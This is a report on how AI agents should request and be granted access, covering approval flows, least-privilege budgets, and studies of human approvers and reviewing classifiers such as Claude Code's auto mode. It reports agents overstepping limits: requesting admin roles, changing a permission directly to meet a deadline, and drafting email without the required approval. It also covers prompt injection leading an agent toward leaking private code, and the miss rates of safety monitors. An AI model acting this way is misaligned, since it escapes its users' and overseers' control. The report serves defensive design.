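Anyone who can start this flow can send unwanted prompts to Maya's phone. CIBA's optional defence is a secret user code, which Maya must supply before a prompt reaches her phone. The application must not store the code, so it has to ask her each time, and she can't enter it if she is away from her desk. Fernandez and colleagues suggest exempting applications that already have a secure connection with the user. That would probably include Maya's agent, so the company needs some other limit on the agent's prompts.

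CIBA is also designed for cases where the approver is the person the application acts for, so it fits when Maya approves her own agent's request. If the repository's owner has to approve the request, the company needs a separate approval workflow, because a token issued to the owner would carry the owner's authority instead of Maya's.

### Asking for too much

An agent that lacks one permission may ask for a role that includes many others too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to provision read-only billing access, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks the coding agent's actions, blocked the attempt because the role didn't match the request.

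Anthropic describes this in two sentences, in an article promoting the feature, so the account is poor evidence of how often such things happen. But it shows that a person's correctly worded request can become a far larger one by the time the agent acts on it.

The best safeguard against overly broad requests is to build each request from the refused call, so that the agent can ask only for the narrowest grant that would let the call through. This causes more interruptions, since fixing a build might need separate approvals to push a branch and open a pull request. Somebody also has to maintain a list of which grant each call needs, which is a lot of work on a large cloud platform.

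### Reasons the agent writes itself

The agent's stated reason is the field an approver is most likely to read, but the approver should trust it least. An agent that has followed a planted instruction may write a sensible explanation for opening the payments library. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation from facts held by the system that issues credentials, such as the task, the permissions requested and the kinds of data the session has already handled.

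These facts are safer but less informative. They would show Maya that the agent wants to push code during a build fix, but not that it has found a wrong version number. It seems reasonable to show the agent's own reason underneath, marked as unverified, although a persuasive one may still influence her.

### Repeated and divided requests

An agent may ask again after a refusal, and a busy approver may eventually give in. Retry limits, like the one in MCP, help prevent this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. But a strict limit can also stop an agent that is only retrying after a network fault, and going back to user approval gives the user more prompts to read.

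An agent could also divide a large request into small ones. Read access to one private repository may look harmless, and so may each of the next seven requests if nobody considers them together. The approver therefore needs to see everything the agent can already access, and the rules have to apply to the total. Enforcing such rules requires tracking grants across sub-agents, and will sometimes stop a long, legitimate task that needs a lot of access. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

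### Waiting for an answer

While a request is pending, the build stays broken and the agent has a reason to try to work around the refusal. It can still do useful work, such as preparing the correction without pushing it. The company can also name a backup approver, though this gives one more person authority over the repository.

Requests should expire, but the right time limit is hard to choose. If it's two minutes, every request Maya receives over lunch will expire before she's back. If it's a whole day, she might approve a push after a colleague has already fixed the build, so the system has to check again that the access is still needed before granting it.

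### Keeping the approval control out of reach

All of this assumes that the agent files a request. Vuppala's team was testing an assistant that could request access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried within seconds to change the permission itself instead of filing a request. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. This is one practitioner's account of one test, but the behaviour is plausible because changing the permission directly was the quickest way to meet the deadline.

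Vuppala gives the agent a connection that can only check access, while a separate provisioning service holds the credential that can change it. Relying on a rule in the agent's instructions instead would be a weak defence. He suggests testing this separation by giving the agent a verified user and an urgent deadline, then letting it try to grant the access. The application should refuse, and the user's permissions should not change.

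The agent must also not be able to approve its own request. A coding agent that controls Maya's browser could click "Allow" for her, so high-risk requests should require something it can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a sign-in key stored on her device). Approving requests this way takes Maya's time. The provisioning service also becomes an attractive target for attackers because it can grant access to many systems.

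### Elastic least privilege

The counter-measures so far are separate fixes. Parkinson and colleagues propose combining several of them in a scheme called elastic least privilege, which charges an agent for every minute it holds extra access. Nobody has tested it yet. It has five parts:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions the agent holds at rest, free of charge.
- The envelope is the most it can receive without a change of policy by its owner. This is the limit that a role ceiling sets elsewhere.
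- The ceiling, in this scheme, is a set of operations and combinations that the agent must never hold at any price. One is the combination banned by Meta's Agents Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that changes things or communicates outside.
- The budget pays for access above the baseline and refills steadily up to a maximum.
- Leases limit how long the agent can hold each extra permission.

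Each kind of operation has a weight: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or deciding who may do what). The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so the agent can hold read access for up to an hour and write access for up to 20 minutes.

The price rises as a session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination's properties the session already has, the multiplier is

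s = 1 / (1 − φ)

With one of the three risky properties, s = 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two, s = 3. Adding the third would make the price infinite, but the system refuses such a request before calculating a price. A session keeps each property until the agent's context is discarded, even if the permission that introduced it has ended.

Repeated requests also cost more. Each new grant g has a "hardening" factor

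h_g = 1 + λ Σ 2^(−a/T)

where the sum covers all earlier requests, including refused ones, and a is how long ago each was made. The setting λ determines how much a request adds, and T is the time after which its effect halves. The full cost per minute is then

ρ = s × Σ h_g w_g

with the sum covering every grant above the baseline. Since the agent pays for everything it holds, dividing a large request into small ones saves nothing, and hardening makes it more expensive.

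The system accepts a request only if the current budget could cover the new total charge for a set period without refilling. If the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its extra access at once. The system groups requests that the budget can't cover and sends them to the owner, as long as they are within the envelope and the ceiling. If the owner approves, the agent receives credit that it can use only for those permissions in that task.

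The proposal's main new idea is to give the agent's planning component the cost of using each tool and the ongoing cost of its unused permissions, and to let it return those permissions early.

### The worked example

In the paper's example, a user maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The agent's baseline lets it read issues on the two public repositories, so every session contains untrusted input. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute, with λ = 0.25 and T = 30 minutes.

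At minute 40, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in the public repository. The agent first requests read access to the code, for a total of 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later, it requests write access. Writing to a public repository is the second risky property, so s rises to 3, and the earlier request raises the hardening factor for writing to about 1.22. The total is now 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. The agent pushes the fix after another six minutes and returns both permissions.

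The task comes to 93 units. Requesting read and write access together for 20 minutes would have come to 240 units and left the agent able to write for more than three times as long.

At minute 90, the agent starts summarising issues in the other public repository and reads a planted instruction to publish the user's private code. From minute 92, it requests read access to one private repository a minute. It gets eight, and its budget use climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The remaining budget is too small for the ninth, so the system sends that request to the owner and adds the next 21 to it. The owner sees one request for 22 private repositories in the middle of an issue summary, which looks suspicious. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses all eight permissions.

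The agent also tries twice to open a public pull request, and the ceiling blocks both attempts. By the second attempt, the agent has lost access to the private code, but that code may still be in its context, so the session still counts as holding sensitive data.

Parkinson and colleagues produced these figures with a short simulation and chose the settings to make the scheme's behaviour visible. The example assumes that the agent responds sensibly to prices during the build fix, and an experiment would mainly need to establish this. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues provide some indirect evidence: showing agents the privilege of their tools reduced over-privileged choices. But those agents were not shown a running cost or a shrinking budget.

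### How much the prices protect

The ceiling was the main defense against the attack. It would have stopped the private code from being published even without the budget. The budget limited the agent to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, but that was ample time to read them. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme limits exposure but not harm, and say that anything irreversible should be under the ceiling or need approval for each use.

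The budget does limit exposure, measured as weight multiplied by minutes held. Over any period, total exposure can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and any credit from the owner. With the example's settings and no extra credit, the limit for an hour is 600 + 60 × 5 = 900, equivalent to holding 15 read permissions for the whole hour. This limit doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, although delays in revoking access can push exposure slightly above it.

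The approach depends on every route to a resource going through the system that issues credentials. A forgotten token in a configuration file would let the agent bypass that system. The labels also have to be right. The example treats writing to a public repository as the third risky property. If Maya's company also applied that label to writing to private repositories, the ceiling would block her build fix in any session that had read both strangers' issues and private code.

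The scheme creates some problems. A manipulated agent can spend the whole budget and leave none for legitimate work. It can also infer from high prices which resources are sensitive. Some ordinary tasks, such as moving private code into a public repository, would need an exception from the owner every time.

### Earlier risk budgets for people

In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that people in the intelligence services spend risk tokens to get access. One token would represent the risk of an average person with Secret clearance reading one document on a screen for one day, and riskier access would take more tokens. Later researchers added markets in which employees could buy tokens.

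Parkinson and colleagues consider budget-aware RBAC (Salim and colleagues, 2013) the most complete of these designs. It gives each person a budget and charges more for roles with more power. Asking for access beyond one's role costs extra, and the price is infinite where separation of duty forbids that access.

| | Budget-aware RBAC for people | Elastic least privilege for agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
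| What costs money | each use of a permission and each request for more | extra access, for every minute the agent holds it |
| How the budget refills | a new budget each round, with unspent money lost | continuously, up to a maximum |
| What happens at zero | the system flags the person for audit | the agent loses its extra access |
| Unused permissions | no signal | a visible cost, which the agent can stop by returning them |

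Salim and colleagues worried that budgets would burden employees with thinking about prices, and asked whether employees would spend whatever was left before a round ended. They also found it hard to set a price for every task. An agent, however, can check the price before every call without tiring, and a budget that refills continuously removes most of the incentive to spend it by a deadline. Pricing is also easier if operations are only classed as reading, writing or administering, though the weights for these classes are still arbitrary.

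However, people had a reason to save, because spending quickly made an audit more likely. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so it may ignore the prices until its budget runs out. Its next request then goes to the owner, who has to decide whether the agent needs the access.

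## Who should approve a request?

When Maya's agent asks to push its correction to the shop repository, Maya could decide whether to allow it, since she started the task, or the engineer who owns the repository could. The company could also write fixed rules in advance or have a second language model review the request. It can use different options for different requests.

### One action or a lasting permission

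Most of the evidence comes from agents that ask before taking a single action, such as running a command. The approver sees the action, and the approval covers it only once. But a 20-minute lease to push code covers every push in those 20 minutes, including any caused by text the agent reads after the lease is approved. The approver therefore has to judge a range of possible actions, and a mistaken approval stays in effect until the lease ends.

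But permission requests should be much rarer than commands. An agent might run a hundred commands while fixing a build and need only one or two leases, so the approver has more time for each request. It isn't obvious which difference matters more, and results about single commands apply only loosely to leases.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

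143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's reviewing classifier, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%.

Approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them, probably explains part of this. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation.

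The study has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer looking at her own production database might read more carefully. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's data on ordinary use gives weaker support. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are for harmless commands, so a careful user would approve most of them too. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

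The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those users probably want a different design, so this doesn't mean that they catch 39% of dangerous plans, but it does suggest that people pay attention when asked about the work they want done. A request for a whole task ("push to the shop repository for 20 minutes to fix the build") is closer to a plan than to a shell command, so Maya might read it more carefully, though nobody has tested this directly.

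### When users write the rules in advance

If people approve requests too readily in the moment, they might do better by deciding beforehand what to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and payments.

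The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three conditions:

- Approval of each action: the participant allowed or refused all 18.
- Model review: a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant.
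- User-written rules: before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approval of each action | Model review | User-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
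| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). The gap between the rules and model review was 14.5 points but was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some extra people for the rules condition without random assignment. Excluding them makes the gap with approval of each action slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

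The rules blocked so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. They then usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The experiment can't settle why these participants approved more than those in the other conditions. People inclined to refuse may have written "never" rules, leaving the more permissive people to answer prompts. That can't explain the whole gap, because about 60% of all overreach went ahead under the rules, compared with about 40% under approval of each action. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that any prompt reaching them had already passed a check.

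Coarse categories also made firm rules unattractive. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the task required. However, participants were just as reluctant to set a firm rule where it would have blocked nothing necessary. Every private-data action in the script was overreach, but participants had no way of knowing that, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" for private data while only ten chose "never".

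Yan measured whether the assistant stayed within its original task, so buying a $12 travel insurance policy counted as a failure even when the user had approved it. The objection that the user's approval authorised the purchase is partly right, since the study didn't measure harm and nobody spent real money. But an agent that can widen its task by asking isn't confined by that task, and Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control in all three conditions, including the one that blocked least.

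### What happens when a model refers cases to people

In Yan's model-review condition, the model correctly identified all seven overreach actions and referred them to the participants, who approved nearly half of the resulting prompts (142 of 308). If the system had blocked those actions outright, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions that the task required.

Yan's participants still did far better than Anthropic's testers. They blocked 59.6% of overreach when they had to approve every action, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan used only 18 prompts, which described familiar things in plain language. The people and tasks also differed, so the comparison only suggests that people decide better when they get a few requests they understand.

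### What existing products offer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between constant prompts and review by a model they could barely inspect or control.

ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the testers found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode used a remote browser for which they could set no permissions, and it freely opened Gmail there. In the Claude chatbot, they selected "Needs approval", but it still created an email draft without asking. Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

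Users need a way to undo a mistaken approval when a grant is lasting. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Michael and Roesner also found that they could withdraw a folder permission from Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app. A lease reduces this problem because it expires automatically.

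### Predicting the user's answer

A system could also spare Maya a prompt by predicting her answer. According to Michael and Roesner, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Yuhao Wu, Ke Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts a user's permission choices from a limited set of earlier ones. If Maya has often let her agent read build logs and always refused it access to customer records, such a system could answer similar requests for her.

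The quality of the predictions depends on the quality of the earlier decisions. If Maya approved most of her prompts without reading them, an accurate predictor will approve most requests too. Her choices may also depend on circumstances that the record leaves out. Yan cites tests of Janus, a system that can turn one decision into a broader rule. In those tests, which used simulated users, a rule suited to one case didn't always suit a later one.

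A prediction of what Maya would want also doesn't show whether she has the authority to allow it. It seems reasonable to use predictions for low-risk reading within permissions she already holds, as long as she can see and correct the predictions, but they are a poor basis for granting write access.

### Asking the owner of the resource

When a request is ambiguous, as Maya's "fix the build" is, asking the user what they meant is better than having anyone else guess. People who read the same request can disagree about what it authorises. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on email, calendar and ticket tasks, and some of its authorisation judgements remained in dispute after human annotators checked them. The annotators agreed that ten of the 13 tasks the benchmark treated as ambiguous needed clarification.

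But Maya can't approve access to the payments library. She is also a biased judge of risks to other people's systems, because she wants her build fixed and someone else would have to deal with the damage. The repository's owner may know, for example, that pushing a branch with a certain name starts a public release.

The need for an owner is clearer when an agent serves many people. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer-service agent. If each customer's wishes determined its permissions, a malicious customer could use it against the others. They cite a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts.

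Owners have weaknesses too, since they know less than Maya about the task and may take hours to reply. The owner of a popular repository could receive requests from every engineer's agent and tire of them as anyone else would. None of the experiments discussed here tested owners, so the case for owner approval rests on the older argument for separation of duty. That case is strongest for requests that exceed the user's own authority or could cause serious damage to others.

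### Fixed rules

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, doesn't get tired and can't be persuaded by a well-written reason. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working example, a platform where agents help scientists run computing workflows. At its "approve" setting, an agent can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always needs confirmation, because changing certain files there could alter the agent's own permissions. Submitting a workflow also needs confirmation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. (A separate "autopilot" setting removes confirmations.)

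Rules work well when the request contains everything that matters. A lease request specifies an operation, a resource and a duration, so a rule can approve up to an hour of read access to any repository that Maya's team owns. Ordinary code can look up who owns the repository.

Shell commands are much harder to judge because their text may not reveal their effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", a common command meant to delete old build files and rebuild. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the old build files, and in another it removes the source code and its entire history. A rule that checks only the command's text can't distinguish the two cases.

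### How a reviewing model works

A second model can consider what the user asked for, which a fixed rule usually can't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the best-documented example:

1. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without review.
2. For anything else, such as a shell command, a classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer on whether to block it. Its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
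3. If the answer is yes, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning through the case before it answers.
4. If it still decides to block the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.

The second check reduces unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. On ordinary work by Anthropic's employees, the quick first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. On a set of real actions in which Claude had overstepped, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

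The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's messages or reasoning, because an agent that has made a bad decision may also have written a convincing case for it, such as a claim that the user had already approved. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because prompt injections usually arrive in them. If a planted file tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't see the file but can still block the agent's attempt to send them, because the user never asked for that.

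When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier caught less overstepping. Withholding those and the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Withholding tool results from the classifier hides facts it needs to judge some actions. If Maya says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4812, the classifier can't check whether that job is hers. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts directly, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. This seems a sensible compromise, because the classifier gets these facts without relying on the agent's account.

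Sub-agents need an extra check because they treat the main agent's instructions as messages from the user, so anything the main agent asks for will look authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction when the main agent hands over the work, and reviews what the sub-agent did before its results go back to the main agent.

Many developers now get a reviewing model by default. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. A project's own settings file can't turn auto mode on, which is useful because a stranger may have written that file.

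### How often the reviewer is wrong

The published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81.0%, mainly because the tests differ so much.

| Test set | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped | 17% | not measured |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | not measured |
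| Planted commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | not measured |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% | not measured |
| AmPermBench, all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| AmPermBench, the 160 actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it was measured on real mistakes by an agent trying to help. There were only 52 of these mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (pull request) didn't authorise overwriting the repository's history.

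The 7% miss rate comes from attacks that Apollo Research inserted into records of real coding sessions. The rate was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo had shared some of the attacks with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic never saw.

Another test that Anthropic commissioned provides little evidence about the reviewer, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran without it.

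*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, an independent test with 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old code branches. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, and the targets the user had authorised were next to similar ones that belonged to somebody else. Ji and colleagues ran the requests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and examined each of the 253 actions that would change something.

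Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions. This was partly because it doesn't review edits to files inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 total actions. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, for example, it often edited the project file that listed them instead. But the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review, and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones.

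This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues point out. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, while AmPermBench concentrates on actions near the limit of what the user authorised. Its test environments also kept important records in editable project files, which made the gap in coverage unusually harmful. The results describe one model and the April 2026 version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had already warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

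AmPermBench may be the more relevant test for permission requests, because an approver has to decide whether a particular job or repository falls within what Maya asked for. The classifier did this badly. A company can avoid some of these errors by having ordinary code look up who owns the resource and leaving the model to judge only whether the request fits the task.

### Showing the reviewer what a command does

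Caper, the system in *Shall We Approve?*, handles commands with hidden effects. It runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection, then gives a reviewing model a short report of which files changed and which connections the command attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested it on 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark and 102 tasks of their own in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites files.

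| | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| CARE, a checker based mainly on fixed rules | 15.0% | 69.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Each hidden-harm task had a safe twin with the same command and a harmless tool. Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins. When the same reviewing model judged without the report, it blocked 61.8%. Strictness alone doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer that can't see a command's effects has to block harmless commands along with harmful ones.

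These are the developers' own results. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the figures may not match Anthropic's product as sold. An attacker could also write a tool that detects the sealed copy and does nothing harmful inside it.

The method doesn't extend directly to leases, since nobody can run 20 minutes of future actions in advance. The nearest equivalent is to let the agent prepare its work without the permission and show the approver the result. Maya would then approve a one-line change to a version number instead of a general right to push.

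Adding a second reviewing model seems less promising. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested reviewers on pairs of cases where the same operation was authorised in only one. A second reviewer removed some errors but also rejected valid authorisation. They also found that many blocks came from failed reviews, for instance because the model's answer was in an unusable format. A company that counts only blocked actions could mistake these failures for correct refusals.

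### Matching the decider to the request

No experiment has compared all four deciders on requests for lasting permissions, so any allocation is partly a judgement. For Maya's company, this one seems reasonable:

| Request | Decider | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the shop's code and build logs for an hour | fixed rule | The risk is low, and the request states everything the rule needs. |
| Push to a new branch of the shop's code for 20 minutes | Maya, once for the task | She knows whether she wanted a code change, and she holds the permission herself. |
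| Read the payments library | the library's owner | Maya can't grant access she doesn't have. |
| Run individual commands during a lease | second model | There are too many for a person, and their effects depend on context. |
| Delete a production database | the database's owner, every time | The damage could be permanent and affect other people. |
| Merge into the main branch | nobody | The agent's role doesn't allow it. |

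Anthropic still recommends human review when the stakes are high, as do Wu and colleagues. Even after a study in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands, this makes sense if the company keeps such requests rare and writes them in plain language. To keep them rare, the rules and the reviewing model should settle routine cases without asking anyone.

When the reviewing model flags an action as exceeding the task, blocking it is usually safer than asking Maya, because Yan's participants said yes so often. The agent can then look for another way, and Maya can still ask for the action in her own words if she wants it. This will block some legitimate work, so it is better suited to actions that are hard to undo.

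The company can also check whether its approvers are still reading the requests. It could use Anthropic's method of occasionally showing them a fake request that nobody should approve, then counting how many refuse. Approving the fake request would grant no access. If most people approve it, the company is sending them too many requests or describing the requests badly.

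## Can denial logs improve the policy?

Approving a request doesn't change the rule that made approval necessary, so Maya's colleagues may have to approve the same lease for one build fix after another, which adds to their approval fatigue. A better rule could remove the need for these approvals, and the denial log contains evidence for what that rule should be. But the log also records the agent's mistakes and failed attacks, which look much like legitimate requests that were denied.

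### From a refusal to a rule

A careful procedure for turning refusals into a policy suggestion has seven steps:

1. The enforcement point records each refusal: the agent, the user, the task, the operation, the resource, and whether the user's permissions, the agent's role or the task grant caused it. It also records who wrote the content the agent had read by then.
2. Software groups refusals that share an operation, a resource and a kind of task. It counts the separate tasks in each group as well as the attempts.
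3. Software or a reviewer sorts the groups by cause.
4. If the cause is a missing permission, software drafts the narrowest rule that would have allowed those actions.
5. It replays the rule on past logs and lists every refused action that the rule would have let through.
6. The owner of the resource accepts, narrows or rejects the rule.
7. An accepted rule gets an expiry date, and the owner renews it only if agents have used it.

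Recording which check refused an action avoids useless policy changes. Maya's agent can't read the payments library because Maya can't. If software added the library to the grant for build fixes, her agent would still be blocked. The agents of people who can read the library would gain access to it, though their build fixes may never need it.

Refusals have four main causes, and only one of them calls for a new rule.

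| Cause | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing permission | Build fixes need a shared repository that the grant leaves out. | Draft a rule. |
| Agent error | The agent guesses the wrong repository name. | Correct the agent or the tool's description. |
| Injected instruction | A stranger's issue tells the agent to read passwords. | Alert the security team. |
| Rule working as intended | The agent tries to merge into the main branch. | Keep the rule and explain it in the refusal. |

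Sorting denials by cause is the hardest step. A language model could do the initial sorting from the recorded fields, leaving out the agent's explanation and any other text an attacker may have influenced. A person should review any groups whose cause is unclear.

### Fifty denials

Suppose the company's log for one month shows 50 refused requests from the coding agent. Thirty-six were attempts to read a repository of shared build scripts, spread across 12 build fixes. Nine were attempts to change the build settings, all in one task. The other five were attempts to read stored secrets, such as passwords, after the agent had read an issue filed by someone outside the company.

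A simple tool might suggest a rule for any request that was denied at least five times. A stricter tool might require the denials to come from three separate tasks, none of which involved content from outsiders.

| Refused action | Refusals | Tasks | Outside content read first | Five refusals | Three tasks, no outside content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the build scripts | 36 | 12 | no | suggests a rule | suggests a rule |
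| Change the build settings | 9 | 1 | no | suggests a rule | no rule |
| Read stored secrets | 5 | 1 | yes | suggests a rule | no rule |

The simple tool would suggest all three. If the company applied the tool's suggestions automatically, the agent would gain access to the secrets because an attacker had made it ask five times. The nine attempts on the build settings may reflect a real need, but a permission request and a lease are a better way to meet a need that arises in one task.

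Three tasks is still an arbitrary number. Twelve affected tasks would be a strong case for a rule if the company ran 15 build fixes that month, but a weak one if it ran 600. The denial log doesn't contain the total number of tasks, so the software also needs a list of the tasks that had no denials.

The condition about outside content can also be too strict. An agent that summarises public issues reads strangers' text in nearly every task, so the tool would never suggest anything for that work. A milder version counts only tasks without outside content and requires at least three of them. If four of the 12 build fixes had involved a stranger's issue, the remaining eight would still be enough.

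The draft rule would then read, "In a build-fix task, the coding agent may read the build-scripts repository." Replaying the 50 refused actions under this rule allows 36 and still blocks the other 14. The owner of the build scripts decides whether to approve the rule, and should see those figures, a few example tasks and the expiry date, perhaps 90 days away. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that approval screens explain what additional access a request would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. Here, the alternative might be to copy the two scripts used in build fixes into the shop repository.

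### One repository or all 300

Software that writes rules may produce broad ones, because a broad rule is short and prevents more refusals later. If an agent is denied access to one repository, the software might suggest letting it read any repository. In a company with 300 repositories, that rule would add access to 299 that no agent had tried to read.

Replaying the log against the broad rule wouldn't reveal the problem. Like the narrow rule, it allows the 36 reads and blocks the other 14 actions, because the log has no entries about the other 299 repositories. The software therefore also has to report how many permissions a rule adds without any evidence for them, which is zero for the narrow rule.

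This problem predates AI agents. In *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*, Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018) pointed out that a real log contains only a small fraction of possible requests, and that earlier methods for learning attribute rules from such logs produced overly permissive rules and then validated them. They proposed a measure of how over-permissive a rule is, called reliability, and accepted only rules whose reliability was above a threshold.

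Some widening is still justified. If agents were refused access to 20 repositories that all belonged to the payments team, one rule for the team's repositories would be easier to review than 20 separate ones, and would probably cover access that agents will need later. A reasonable test is to draft the rule from the first half of the log and check whether agents tried to use the extra access in the second half.

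### What refusals leave out

A refusal shows that the agent attempted something, but not that the task required it. In the test by Yang and colleagues, agents turned to a more powerful tool after a dropped connection. Such agents would fill the denial log with requests that look necessary. Checking how the tasks ended helps show which access was needed. If the agent fixed 10 of the 12 builds without the shared scripts, it probably didn't need them much.

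One denial can also keep later ones out of the log. Suppose a build fix requires reading the scripts, pushing a branch and opening a pull request, and the agent has none of these permissions. It stops at the first step, so the log records only that denial. Once the owner allows reading, the push fails, and once the owner allows pushing, the pull request fails. If each change takes a week to approve, the company needs three weeks to find out what one build fix requires.

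People adapt to refusals too. After the agent fails twice, Maya may stop asking it to fix builds and fix them herself. Refusals then stop appearing in the log, so the problem looks solved.

Refusals can only justify wider access. To decide which permissions to remove, the company needs a usage log, which records the actions that the enforcement point allowed. Even then, an unused permission isn't always unnecessary. A permission for restoring backups, for example, may go unused for a year and then matter a great deal.

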